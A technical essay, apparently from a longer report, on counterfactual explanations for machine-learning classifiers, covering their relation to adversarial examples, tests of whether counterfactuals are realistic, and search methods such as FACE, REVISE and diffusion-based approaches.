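Freiesleben thinks closeness matters for a counterfactual because people read the changes as causes. Suppose the nearest approved case differs from a rejected applicant only in having a higher income. If the bank instead shows her a case with that income and a different gender, she will think her gender counted against her, even if it made no difference to the decision. He considers closeness a smaller difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples than misclassification, since a case that is only fairly close may still be informative.

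He also argues that their aims do not distinguish the two, because the same altered input can serve either purpose. Attackers usually want changes that people overlook, while people who need an explanation want a few changes that they can understand. But an attacker may prefer a realistic change because it arouses less suspicion, and someone may ask for a counterfactual to deceive the system.

Freiesleben offers an explanation for why searches on images so often end in misclassified inputs. He points out that real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and that training photographs of different classes are far apart in it. The classifier still has to assign every point in this space to one of a limited number of classes. So if it gives a different label to an input very close to a photograph of a dog, it probably never learned to handle that input, and the label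 is unreliable. He thinks such inputs are often realistic but unfamiliar, whereas Wachter and colleagues placed them outside the space of real images.

This risk is lower with a loan form because it has fewer features, they depend on one another in simpler ways, and the models often extrapolate better. Distance measures that favour changing few features also leave many of the relations between features intact, and developers can add limits that keep the search near real cases. None of these removes the risk altogether, as the applicant with the imaginary pets shows.

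Misclassification is easy to recognise in a picture, because people can see that it still shows a dog. It is much harder to recognise in lending, because nobody can check whether the altered applicant would have repaid when she does not exist. If an income of £44,000 would make her a reliable borrower, the counterfactual describes a real difference between good and bad risks. If the lender is wrong about people with her history and that income, the same counterfactual is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, and nobody can tell from the explanation which case applies.

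Browne and Swift suggest instead that people can check a photograph's label, but when a bank uses a prediction to grant or refuse a loan, there is no truth outside the decision to check it against. On this view, it would make no sense to call the altered applicant misclassified. That seems right about whether she gets the loan, but the lender uses the model to predict repayment, and those predictions can be wrong. If the model approved applicants for having more pets, the lender would lose money on them.

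Freiesleben's definition is clearer than the alternatives, but a program searching for counterfactuals can't use it as a test. To reject misclassified results, the program would need the true class of every altered input, which is what the classifier is supposed to determine.

### Features that people cannot see

Freiesleben explains the invisible change mainly as a failure on unfamiliar inputs. He also describes an account by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that he calls radically different. They argued that adversarial examples arise from non-robust features, which are patterns in the training data that predict the class well but can be reversed by tiny changes to the input. A classifier that uses these features relies on real information that people happen not to use.

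Suppose, in the 10,000-pixel example, that real photographs of cats are on average 0.01 lighter where the weights are positive and 0.01 darker where they are negative, compared with a picture exactly on the decision boundary. Photographs of dogs have the reverse pattern. No person could see the pattern, but the average cat would score 5 and the average dog −5. As long as individual photographs did not differ too much from these averages, the classifier would be right about nearly all of them. Changing each pixel of the dog's photograph by 0.01 would remove the pattern typical of dogs, and changing each by another 0.01 would add the one typical of cats.

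On this account, the counterfactual is accurate. The classifier learned to use the faint pattern from real photographs, and it would have labelled the image "cat" if that pattern had been different. This tells an engineer something important about what the classifier relies on, even though the picture looks meaningless. Although the counterfactual is useless as advice, it may also help someone contest a decision, since it shows that a change with no visible significance would have reversed it.

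Oueslati and colleagues agree that adversarial images exploit non-robust features, but consider the resulting counterfactuals untrustworthy because they do not show which features would have to change for a different decision. This conflates changing the classifier's decision with changing the animal in the picture. The faint pattern is what would have to change for this classifier to decide differently, even though it would not make the picture show a different animal. Someone who wants to learn about the model therefore needs to know the pattern, while someone who wants to learn about cats and dogs needs to know what would change the animal.

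Oueslati and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual for a brain scan could help a doctor tell whether the shape, size or texture of a region led a classifier to diagnose a tumour. If the search is restricted to realistic scans, it might return one with a smaller region that the classifier labels "no tumour". The doctor could reasonably conclude that the classifier responds to size, but she couldn't tell from this scan whether an invisible change to the original would also have reversed the diagnosis. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Training* that one can generate plausible counterfactuals even for models that are highly vulnerable to implausible ones.

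An accurate counterfactual may still fail as an explanation. Freiesleben uses "explanation" only for a presentation of the counterfactual that a person can understand, and two pictures that look identical do not meet this condition. Magnifying the difference between them many times would show where the pixels changed, but probably not what the pattern means. An engineer could at least conclude that the classifier is sensitive to something invisible, but a patient or loan applicant would need much more help.

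How much the invisible change reveals also depends on which account of adversarial examples is correct. Freiesleben reports that Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples lie mainly where real data is very rare, and that Tanay and Griffin place them slightly outside the real data, near a tilted decision boundary. If either account is right, the change shows how the classifier treats unfamiliar inputs and may reveal little about its decisions on normal photographs. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the change shows part of what makes those decisions accurate. The counterfactual is true of the classifier in all these cases, so an ugly counterfactual is not by itself evidence that the search went wrong.

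### Attack methods in recent work

The problem persists with newer image models. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, still describe standard gradient methods for images as prone to producing adversarial examples. Their own method applies the attack to a compact representation of the image instead of the individual pixels, so that the result stays close to the images that a generative model can produce. They tested it on handwritten digits and celebrity faces, and added scores for how much named characteristics of the image had changed, so that the recipient doesn't have to rely on the picture alone.

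Other researchers use attacks to find explanations that earlier methods would miss. *ATEX-CF* (2026) deals with graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items and could, for example, classify bank accounts partly by the payments between them. Traditional counterfactuals for these models delete links until the classification changes. *ATEX-CF* also adds links, using strategies from attackers, who have become good at finding links that have a large effect when added. An explanation could then say that an account would have been classified differently if it had made a certain payment, which deletion alone could never show.

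Altmeyer and colleagues use the similarity between counterfactuals and adversarial examples to train better classifiers. During training, they repeatedly run the gradient search from training cases towards another class. They treat counterfactuals that have not yet reached the required probability for that class as adversarial examples, and train the classifier to label them correctly. They compare the finished counterfactuals with real cases of the target class. They therefore separate the two by how far the search has got, whereas Freiesleben would separate them by their true class. The resulting classifiers were harder to fool and had more plausible counterfactuals, which suggests that adversarial vulnerability and implausible counterfactuals have a common cause in what the classifier has learned.

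Freiesleben had warned that borrowing attackers' methods is not always safe, because many attacks are not designed to find the nearest input. The fast gradient sign method, for example, changes every feature by the same amount, in whichever direction favours the new class. In the 10,000-pixel example, where all the weights have the same size, a step of 0.01 gives exactly the nearest counterfactual. For the loan applicant, whose income and savings have different weights, the method gives an income of £32,800 and savings of £6,800. The lender would approve this too, but its straight-line distance from her present situation is about 17% greater than that of the nearest counterfactual, £30,800 and £7,300. The difference would not matter to an attacker, but a lender that presented the result as the smallest change would be telling her something false.

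## Testing whether a counterfactual is realistic

A search program cannot find out whether an invented applicant would have repaid her loan, but it can check how closely she resembles real applicants. Researchers call a counterfactual that passes such a check plausible. They use the word for several different conditions:

- Each feature value lies within the range found in real cases.
- The values are likely in combination.
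- Real cases, usually of the target class, lie nearby.
- A path leads from the counterfactual to a real case of the target class, with the same prediction all the way.
- A second model, or a person, also assigns the counterfactual to the target class.

Some definitions of a realistic counterfactual combine more than one test. For example, *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) requires that the counterfactual's values fall within the observed range and that it is not an outlier.

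### Ordinary values in an unlikely combination

Suppose height and shoe size, measured in standard deviations from the average, have a correlation of 0.9. Someone at (1, 1) is fairly tall and has fairly large feet. Someone at (1, −1) is just as tall but has fairly small feet. Both people would pass a check of each value separately, and both points are the same straight-line distance from the average.

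The squared Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two standardised features with values a and b and correlation ρ, it is

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

D² is therefore 0.2/0.19 = 1.05 for (1, 1) and 3.8/0.19 = 20 for (1, −1). If the features follow a normal distribution, the probability density is proportional to exp(−D²/2), which makes (1, −1) about 13,000 times less likely than (1, 1). Among 1,000 people, we would expect about 40 within a quarter of a standard deviation of (1, 1) and nobody that close to (1, −1).

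The formula assumes that the data form a single oval cloud. If they form two separate clouds, the average lies in the empty space between them, where D² is zero, the best possible score.

### Distance to real cases

Another test avoids this assumption by measuring the average distance to the k nearest training cases:

closeness(x') = (1/k) Σᵢ d(x', xᵢ)

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compare a counterfactual with its five nearest real cases by adding up the absolute differences. Any counterfactual that barely differs from the original input does well on this test, because the original is close to real cases or is one of them. Comparing the counterfactual only with real cases of the target class avoids this problem.

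*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) instead averages the distance to all the training cases of the target class, which can hide a gap in the data. Suppose half the approved borrowers asked for £5,000 and half for £20,000. A request for £12,500, which nobody made, is on average £7,500 away from the approved requests, and so is a request for £5,000, which half the approved borrowers made.

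Any fixed cut-off for these distances is also hard to justify. A gap of £1,000 to the nearest real income is large where incomes are £100 apart and small where they are £10,000 apart. The local outlier factor (LOF) deals with this by comparing how crowded the counterfactual's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are:

reach(x, z) = the larger of d(x, z) and the distance from z to its own k-th nearest neighbour

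density(x) = 1 / (average of reach(x, z) over the k nearest neighbours z)

LOF(x) = (average density of the k neighbours) / density(x)

A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 is normal, and a much larger one indicates an outlier. *ACE* (2025) discards any counterfactual with an LOF above the common cut-off of 1.5. *CONFEX* (2025) reports only whether a counterfactual is an inlier (+1) or an outlier (−1), so readers can't tell how narrowly it passed or failed.

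Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, measure the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified case of its predicted class, then divide it by the distance from that case to its own nearest neighbour in the class. A higher score suggests a less realistic counterfactual. For one flower in the iris data set, one search method's counterfactual scored 0.82 and another's scored 12.98. The second method scored 3 or less for 86.7% of the test flowers, but around 14 for some of the others. An average over all the flowers would partly hide these high scores.

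LOF compares the density around a point only with the density around its neighbours, so it can rate an unrealistic counterfactual as normal. For example, if six files contain similar typing errors, a counterfactual next to them can get a value near 1 with k = 5. LOF can also rate a point close to normal cases as an outlier. According to *DCFO* (2025), which deals with explaining outliers, moving an outlier to the nearest normal case does not guarantee that it becomes normal. Some methods, such as *FCx* (2026), use LOF during the search, so a good LOF value for their counterfactuals is weak evidence of realism.

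### Reconstruction by an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the input from it. If we train one on real cases, it should reconstruct similar cases well and unfamiliar ones badly. The test is the reconstruction error,

error(x') = ‖x' − AE(x')‖²

where AE(x') is the reconstruction.

For height and shoe size, the simplest autoencoder with a one-number code keeps only a person's position along the diagonal. It reconstructs (1, 1) perfectly and turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), an error of 2. But it also reconstructs (5, 5) perfectly, although this combination is even less likely than (1, −1). A simple range check would probably reject (5, 5).

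Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that linear autoencoders can reconstruct inputs perfectly at any distance from the training data. They found similar failures in non-linear ones. After training an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, they constructed an image that resembled none of these digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. The problem did not appear in every training run, so an autoencoder that seems to work may still fail on some counterfactuals.

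Van Looveren and Klaise adapted the test to the target class in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019). Their IM1 score compares how well two autoencoders reconstruct the counterfactual. It divides the error of the one trained on the target class by the error of the one trained on the original class, so lower is better. When they changed a 5 into a 3, an unconvincing result scored 1.81 and a better one 1.04. But *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that reconstruction quality may vary across classes. A poor 1 could then score better than a good 8 because 1s are easier to reconstruct.

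### Agreement from a second model

The oracle score is the share of counterfactuals that a second classifier, called the oracle, assigns to the same class as the explained model:

oracle score = (number of counterfactuals c with f(c) = o(c)) / (number of counterfactuals)

Here f is the explained model and o the oracle. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, proposed it because a tiny adversarial change often works only on the model it targets. They compared IM1 and the oracle score on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces, where the counterfactuals added or removed makeup:

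| Search method | IM1, digits | Oracle score, digits | IM1, faces | Oracle score, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 gradient method | 0.99 | 73% | 0.98 | 83% |
| Prototypes | 0.99 | 38% | 0.99 | 33% |
| Generative model | 0.88 | 93% | 1.03 | 90% |

The generative method's pictures looked the most realistic, and the oracle score ranked them first on both data sets. IM1 ranked them first only for digits, and for faces it gave a slightly better score to the gradient method, whose changes looked unrealistic. The generative method was applied to a different classifier from the other two methods, which may account for some of the differences.

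The oracle score also depends heavily on the oracle. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixel values of the same digit pictures and retrained the models used for scoring, the gradient method's score fell from 73% to 48%.

A high score does not prove that the class is right. If the training data contain a misleading pattern, such as a chance link between owning pets and repaying loans, the explained model and the oracle may both learn it and approve an applicant because the counterfactual added pets. A low score may just mean that the explained model has a peculiarity the oracle lacks, which an engineer would want the explanation to reveal.

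### A path to a real case

A classifier can give favourable decisions in small regions that contain no real favourable cases. Suppose a random forest refuses loan requests between £7,000 and £15,000, except those from £9,400 to £9,500, which it approves because of how its trees happen to divide the data. Nobody in the training data repaid a loan in that range. An applicant who asks for £10,000 would be told that the model would have approved £9,500. This is true of the model, and £9,500 is an ordinary amount.

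In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that does not cross the decision boundary connects it to a training case that the model correctly assigns to the same class. Otherwise, they call it unjustified. Their reasoning is that the model puts two cases connected in this way in the same class for similar reasons.

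A program cannot check every point on a path, so the test uses an ε-chain. This is a finite sequence of points from the counterfactual to the real case, in which each point is less than ε from the next and all receive the same prediction. With ε = £50, a chain from £9,500 to a repaid loan of £7,000 would have to include amounts that the forest refuses, so the counterfactual is unjustified. With ε = £3,000, the chain could skip those amounts, and the test would wrongly accept the counterfactual as justified.

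To find out how common unjustified counterfactuals are near a given input x, Laugel and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly assigns to another class, and take the ball around x that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points evenly from the ball and run the classifier on them.
3. Find each sampled point's distance to its nearest sampled neighbour, and set ε to the largest of these distances.
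4. Take the points with the same prediction as the training case and group them with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that here joins points up to ε apart. Those in the training case's group are justified.
5. For the other groups, extend the search outwards to the next training case of that class, sample the added layer and check for connections. Repeat until every group has either reached a real case or stopped growing. Groups that never reach one are unjustified.

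They applied this to data on iris flowers, Boston house prices and criminal reoffending, and to an artificial data set of two interlocking half-moons. They used a random forest of 200 trees as the classifier for every data set. For the Boston data, they also used a support vector classifier, which draws smoother boundaries.

A second experiment tested three search methods on inputs where more than 25% of the sampled nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. HCLS searches for the highest probability of the target class within a set distance, Growing Spheres for the nearest counterfactual, and LORE for one that changes as few features as possible.

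| Data and classifier | Inputs with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | HCLS: justified in risky regions | Growing Spheres: justified in risky regions | LORE: justified in risky regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons, forest | 37% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston, forest | 63% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston, support vector | 29% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Reoffending, forest | 81% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

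Between 29% and 81% of inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, but these were often a small share of the possible counterfactuals. The average share was 26.6% for the reoffending data and 16% for the random forest trained on the Boston data.

In the risky regions, 63% to 100% of the counterfactuals the methods produced were justified. Picking counterfactuals at random from these regions would have made fewer than 75% of them justified. All three methods did considerably better than that on the Boston and reoffending data, so the results show a real risk of artefacts, but they don't show that most counterfactuals in these regions are artefacts.

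Laugel and colleagues suggest that HCLS and LORE did slightly better because they accept more distant counterfactuals, which are less likely to land in a small isolated region. A follow-up paper, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), found that the learning algorithm also has a large effect. Logistic regression, for example, has no isolated regions, because its boundary is flat and a straight line between two points on the same side never crosses it.

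The test also needs the training data, and Laugel (2020) notes in the doctoral thesis *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"* that its random sampling can change the result from one run to the next. A justified counterfactual can also be absurd. For example, a lender whose linear score rises with income would approve an income of £1 billion, and this counterfactual counts as justified because an unbroken line of approved incomes connects it to a real borrower.

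### Adversarial examples that pass the path test

The path test is of little use for images. In his thesis, Laugel tested adversarial examples made from handwritten digits, and all of them were justified. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found something similar in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), using a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They took 1,000 pairs, each made up of a real photograph and an image of something else altered to get the same label, and found a path between the two images in every case. They also found paths when the altered image had started as random noise.

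Newer networks seem to have similarly connected regions. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, built 1,000 closed loops of identically labelled images for each of six ImageNet classifiers. They could fill every loop with a surface of images that kept the label at all the points they checked. This suggests that the regions are connected and have no holes, at least at the resolution tested.

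The images along these paths do not have to look real. Because images have thousands of pixels, a path between two of them has many ways around a region that the classifier labels differently, whereas the path from £9,500 to £7,000 has to cross the refused amounts. A path can therefore connect an adversarial picture of a dog to a real picture of a cat even if the images near the dog's end do not look like a cat.

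### Realistic cases with the wrong label

Even a realistic counterfactual may not truly belong to the target class. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants it predicts will repay, but 20% of them default. A counterfactual identical to one of those defaulters would pass any test of range, density or distance to approved applicants, even though it describes a real person who did not repay.

The search for the nearest counterfactual makes such errors more likely because it stops at the decision boundary. If the lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and the model estimates these chances accurately, about half the people at the boundary will default. A target further past the boundary would give better odds of repayment.

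In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) generated images by shifting, stretching and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew exactly which images belonged to the data manifold. Ordinary adversarial examples were outside it, and the closest image on the manifold was almost always the original image. But when they searched only on the manifold, they could still find letters that the classifier misread, though this was harder.

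They call an altered image an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier changes its label even though the original class is still the most likely one under the true data distribution. They regard these as ordinary errors on new cases. Restricting a search to realistic inputs therefore excludes many adversarial tricks, but the search can still turn up the classifier's ordinary errors.

Comparing a counterfactual's distances to the two classes doesn't show whether it is realistic either. The trust score that Liedeker and colleagues use divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. A counterfactual 100 units from its predicted class and 200 from the other gets a good score of 2, even if all real cases are within 1 unit of their neighbours.

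### Why density is hard to estimate

Distances between images can be misleading. In the 10,000-pixel example, the adversarial copy differs from the dog's photograph by 0.01 in each pixel, a Euclidean distance of 1. If another real photograph of the same dog differs by 0.2 in each pixel, its distance is 20. In a nearest-neighbour test, the adversarial copy would score as far more typical than the second real photograph. Comparing it only with cats would not help much, because such a small change leaves the picture about as far from every cat as the original photograph was.

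Researchers usually approximate the manifold of images with a generative model, so the model's errors affect the test. Stutz and colleagues found that some of the letters from their learned approximation were slightly different from any the true process could have produced.

Tabular data that mixes numbers and categories causes different problems. Ten features with five categories each have almost 9.8 million combinations, so a data set the size of Adult must lack more than 99% of them, even though most of the missing ones may be possible. Nearby values can fill such gaps for continuous features, but a combination of categories, such as being a nurse who rents, is not halfway between two others.

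The choice of distance function also affects which counterfactuals seem realistic. Identical rows, which are common in tables with few categories, can distort the local outlier factor (LOF). If an applicant's nearest real case has enough exact copies, its local density is infinite, and LOF scores any difference from it as extreme.

Categorical features can also limit attempts to improve plausibility. Altmeyer and colleagues' training method improved plausibility by around 10% on three real tabular datasets but had no significant effect on the Adult dataset. They suggest that Adult's many categorical features prevented the method from generating enough valid counterfactuals during training.

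### Running the tests and reading the results

It makes sense to begin with the cheapest tests, since a second model's opinion of an impossible input is worth little:

1. Run the explained model on the exact values the recipient will see, after any rounding.
2. Check the range of each value, the meaning of any codes, and known relations between features, such as age and number of pregnancies.
3. Measure the distance to the nearest real cases of the target class, and the LOF. Do the same for real cases kept out of the comparison data, to see which results are normal.
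4. If the table has few features, look for a path to a real case.
5. Look up the true outcomes of the nearest real cases, then run a second model of a different type.
6. If the input is an image, ask a person what it shows.

If each value is plausible on its own but no real cases are nearby, the combination may be impossible, or it may describe a small group that the data barely cover. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which. If real cases of the target class are nearby but no path connects the counterfactual to them, the favourable decision is probably an artefact of training. The counterfactual is then poor advice, because retraining could remove that decision, but the engineers should know about it. If a path exists but no real cases are close, the model is extrapolating.

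When a counterfactual passes the realism tests but the second model assigns it a different class, the outcomes of similar real people are better evidence than either model's prediction. If most of them defaulted, the explained model is probably wrong about such applicants. The counterfactual still correctly describes what would change that model's decision, so it can help an applicant who wants the loan.

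Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting both a measure of realism and one that uses other classifiers, because each can miss failures that the other detects. Averaging the two would hide these disagreements. The average might also fail to predict what recipients find convincing, since Liedeker and colleagues found that combinations of measures matched human ratings poorly.

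## Keeping the search close to real data

A lender that checks its counterfactuals for realism only after the search may have to discard them all. It can instead build realism into the search. Researchers have restricted the search to real cases, penalised unrealistic results, and added a second model that has learned what real data look like. Some have retrained the classifier itself. Adding a second model often gives the most convincing results, but part of their realism then comes from that model rather than from the classifier.

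### Real cases and the paths between them

The smallest change to the original objective is to require that the counterfactual be somebody in the training data:

min d(x, x') over all training cases x' that receive the wanted prediction

Using the nearest real case that the model approves as the counterfactual requires only the data and a distance function, and it works with any classifier. The counterfactual is certainly possible, because a real person had those values. If the lender considers only borrowers who repaid, the search also avoids most cases that the model approved by mistake.

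Two people rarely differ in just one or two entries, though, so the explanation tends to be long, and the change is usually larger than needed to change the decision. The lender also discloses a real customer's figures, which it could avoid by using an invented case.

The nearest approved person may also be somebody the applicant could never become. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who hears that she should double her salary, which may be hard unless she first gains more skills. Their method looks for an approved case that she could reach in small steps, each of which resembles a step between real people:

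1. Treat every training case as a point in a network.
2. Link two points if they are no more than ε apart and a person could move from one to the other. A link that would make someone younger, for example, is not allowed.
3. Give each link a cost, which is its length multiplied by −log p. Here p is the estimated density of real data at the link's midpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. List the possible destinations. These are cases that the model approves with enough confidence, such as 75%, and that have enough real data around them.
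5. Find the cheapest route from the applicant to any destination with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest routes.

The second step of the published pseudocode contains an error. It leaves out a link only if two cases are too far apart and the move between them is feasible, so it would link cases even when the move is infeasible.

The logarithm gives a large weight to links that cross regions with little data. Suppose an approved case is 4 units away across a gap where the density is 0.001. That link has a weight of 4 × 6.9 = 27.6. A detour of three links, each 2 units long and with a density of 0.1, has a total weight of 6 × 2.3 = 13.8. FACE therefore takes the detour, although it is 50% longer.

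Poyiadzi and colleagues demonstrated the method with pictures rather than scores. On artificial data with two features, strict settings gave no counterfactual, looser settings gave a good one, and even looser settings gave a bad one. On handwritten digits, the route from a 0 passed through other zeros and ended at an 8.

The results therefore depend heavily on ε. A small value keeps the search closer to the data, but *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) points out that it excludes people in sparse regions, such as members of underrepresented groups. They may get no explanation, although an ordinary search would have found one.

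The network can also become very large, since the 48,842 people in the Adult data form about 2.4 billion ordered pairs. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used a version of FACE whose memory use grows with the square of the number of cases, so it had to use a sample of the data. Checking only the midpoint of each link is also a shortcut. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) gives the full formula, which adds up −log p along the whole route.

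A route through the data also links different people recorded at one moment, so it does not show how any one person's situation changed. Poyiadzi and colleagues did not compare their suggestions with real changes, leaving that to future work.

### Penalties for unfamiliar inputs

A search can go on inventing cases if the objective penalises unfamiliar ones. In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, Van Looveren and Klaise minimise

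c · L_pred + β‖x' − x‖₁ + ‖x' − x‖² + γ‖x' − AE(x')‖² + θ‖ENC(x') − proto‖²

L_pred favours a change of class, and the next two terms measure the distance from the original. The fourth term, which comes from earlier work by Dhurandhar and colleagues, is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, AE. The last term, which is new, uses a prototype of another class and ENC, the first half of the autoencoder, which compresses an input into a code. The prototype is the average code of the K cases closest to the original among those that the classifier assigns to that class. For tabular data without an autoencoder, the K-th nearest case of the class can serve as the prototype.

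They illustrate why the reconstruction error is not enough with a house that a model values at less than £500,000. Increasing the number of bedrooms in the house's data raises the valuation above that figure. An autoencoder trained on all houses may reconstruct the altered house well because it still resembles houses in general, but its floor area is typical of a cheaper house. Guiding the search toward a prototype from the more expensive class would increase the floor area as well.

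The same thing happened with handwritten digits. With the autoencoder alone, the search turned a 5 into an image that the classifier labelled 3, but the autoencoder's reconstruction of that image was clearly a 5. When Van Looveren and Klaise added the prototype, the search changed more of the image, and the result looked like a 6 and was classified as one.

They generated 1,500 counterfactual digits with each version of the objective. IM1 is their own realism score, and lower is better:

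| Terms in the objective | Seconds per search | IM1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, distance | 13.1 | 1.56 |
| Prediction, distance, autoencoder | 8.4 | 1.36 |
| Prediction, distance, prototype | 3.1 | 1.16 |
| Distance, prototype | 1.9 | 1.10 |

The prototype made the search much faster by giving it a target to move x' toward. The gain in realism is less certain, because the method had a low oracle score on handwritten digits.

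The version in the last row did best, and its objective has no prediction term. It used the classifier to label the data for the prototypes and to check after each step whether the class had changed, but the classifier's gradient did not influence the direction of the search.

Bobek and colleagues build their plausibility penalty from explicit relations between features, which a program can learn from data or an expert can write down. With a linear relation, changing one feature requires a matching change in another. A conditional relation can rule out a combination, for example by giving pregnancy a probability of zero for men. Experts can read and correct these relations, which they can't do with an autoencoder, but the penalty doesn't cover any relation that was left out.

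### Searching among a generator's codes

A penalty discourages unrealistic inputs without ruling them out. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, went further and let the search see only what a generative model can produce. Their method, REVISE, usually relies on a variational autoencoder, whose training encourages codes between those of real cases to produce realistic cases too. The search adjusts the code z instead of the features:

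min over z of loss(f(G(z)), y') + λ · d(x, G(z))

The generator G turns a code into a case. The search starts from the code of the person's data and follows the gradient until the classifier's decision changes. It therefore needs gradients from both the classifier and the generator.

We can work this out for the lender that computes 0.05 × income + 0.2 × savings − 3, with both amounts in thousands of pounds. The applicant has an income of £30,000 and savings of £4,000. Suppose that savings among real applicants are always a fifth of income minus £2,000. A generator with a one-number code then produces only cases of the form

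G(z) = (z, z/5 − 2)

The applicant's code is 30. A generated case with code z scores 0.09z − 3.4, which reaches zero at z = 37.8, so REVISE would find an income of £37,800 and savings of £5,600. The unrestricted search found £30,800 and £7,300, which is closer to the applicant but off the line.

Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on data about credit-card customers who were likely to default. It changed a median of nine features per customer, compared with two for an earlier method by Ustun and colleagues, which handles only linear classifiers. But the earlier method's suggestions could be extreme. One was for a customer to raise the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and change marital status.

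When the classifier was a neural network, REVISE produced an impossible counterfactual for the same customer. The latest bill was 2,060, but the highest bill in the last six months, a period that includes the latest bill, was 1,549. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction. The generator had learned roughly how the two amounts are related, but not that the latest bill can never exceed the highest.

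Their results also suggest that the generator largely determined the size of the changes. When they multiplied λ, the weight on distance, by a million, the average distance stayed near 3,607. This may be because a generator rarely reproduces a case exactly. If it turned the applicant's own code into an income of £30,400 and savings of £3,700, the explanation would include changes unrelated to the decision.

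C-CHVAE, which Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci introduced in 2020, needs no gradient from the classifier, so it also works with decision trees. It samples codes at increasing distances from the person's own code until one produces a case with the wanted prediction. Its generator takes the features that must not change, such as age or sex, as given and produces only the others. Apart from these fixed features, the search is the same one that attackers use to find realistic adversarial examples.

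For images, *Clarity* (2022) found that REVISE's results were generally better and less noisy than those of searches over pixels, although some were still unrealistic. The paper proposed averaging the loss over several classifiers, which may produce better pictures. But if only one of those classifiers makes the decision, the explanation partly describes the others.

### Diffusion and flow models for images

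Variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry pictures, so most recent work on images uses diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image in many small steps. To make a counterfactual, a program adds noise to a photograph until some of its detail disappears, then removes the noise while steering the picture towards the target class. Each step combines two directions:

∇ log p(x | y') = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y' | x)

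The first term on the right points towards realistic images, and the second towards images that the classifier assigns to class y'.

The second term is a problem because an ordinary classifier is unreliable on half-noisy images. The DiME method instead gives the classifier an estimate of the clean image at every step, which takes around 1,800 steps per counterfactual according to Oueslati and colleagues. Their concept-based method avoids the problem because its classifier is part of the diffusion model. It uses gradients to find the parts of the image that matter for a concept such as "smiling", changes those parts to fit the new concept, and pulls the rest back towards the original photograph.

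On photographs of celebrities, a separate classifier recognised the intended change in 97.9% of this method's counterfactuals, compared with 99.8% for an existing diffusion method. This method changed the pixels 31% less on average, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its images, compared with 3.8% for the existing method. But a hospital that already has a classifier would still need another way to explain it.

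Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, replace the gradual removal of noise with a direct route from one class to another. They train a network v to give the direction in which an image should move. For each pair of classes, they take images that the classifier assigns to them and match every image x₀ from the first class with a similar image x₁ from the second. A point on the straight line between them is

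xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1

and the network minimises

‖v(xₜ, t, y₀, y₁) − (x₁ − x₀)‖² + λ · t · loss(f(xₜ + δv), y₁)

The first term trains v to point from x₀ to x₁. The second rewards a small step of size δ in that direction if the step makes the classifier more likely to predict y₁. After training, no search is necessary. The program starts with a new photograph and follows v in 40 small steps.

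On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, each 32 pixels wide, all of CounterFlow's results received the wanted label. FastDiME, a quicker version of DiME, succeeded for only 16% and needed about 900 times as much computation. Sevellec and colleagues have not tested CounterFlow on larger photographs, and its network must be retrained for each new classifier.

In most of the examples shown, the label changes early and the remaining steps only make the picture more typical of its new class. These later steps help a viewer recognise a truck, for example, but they make the total change larger than was needed to alter the classifier's decision.

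### Training a better classifier

So far the classifier has stayed the same. If it gives unrealistic inputs the wanted label too readily, the lender can also retrain it. Adversarially robust training replaces each training case with the worst nearby version of it:

min over θ of the average of: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)

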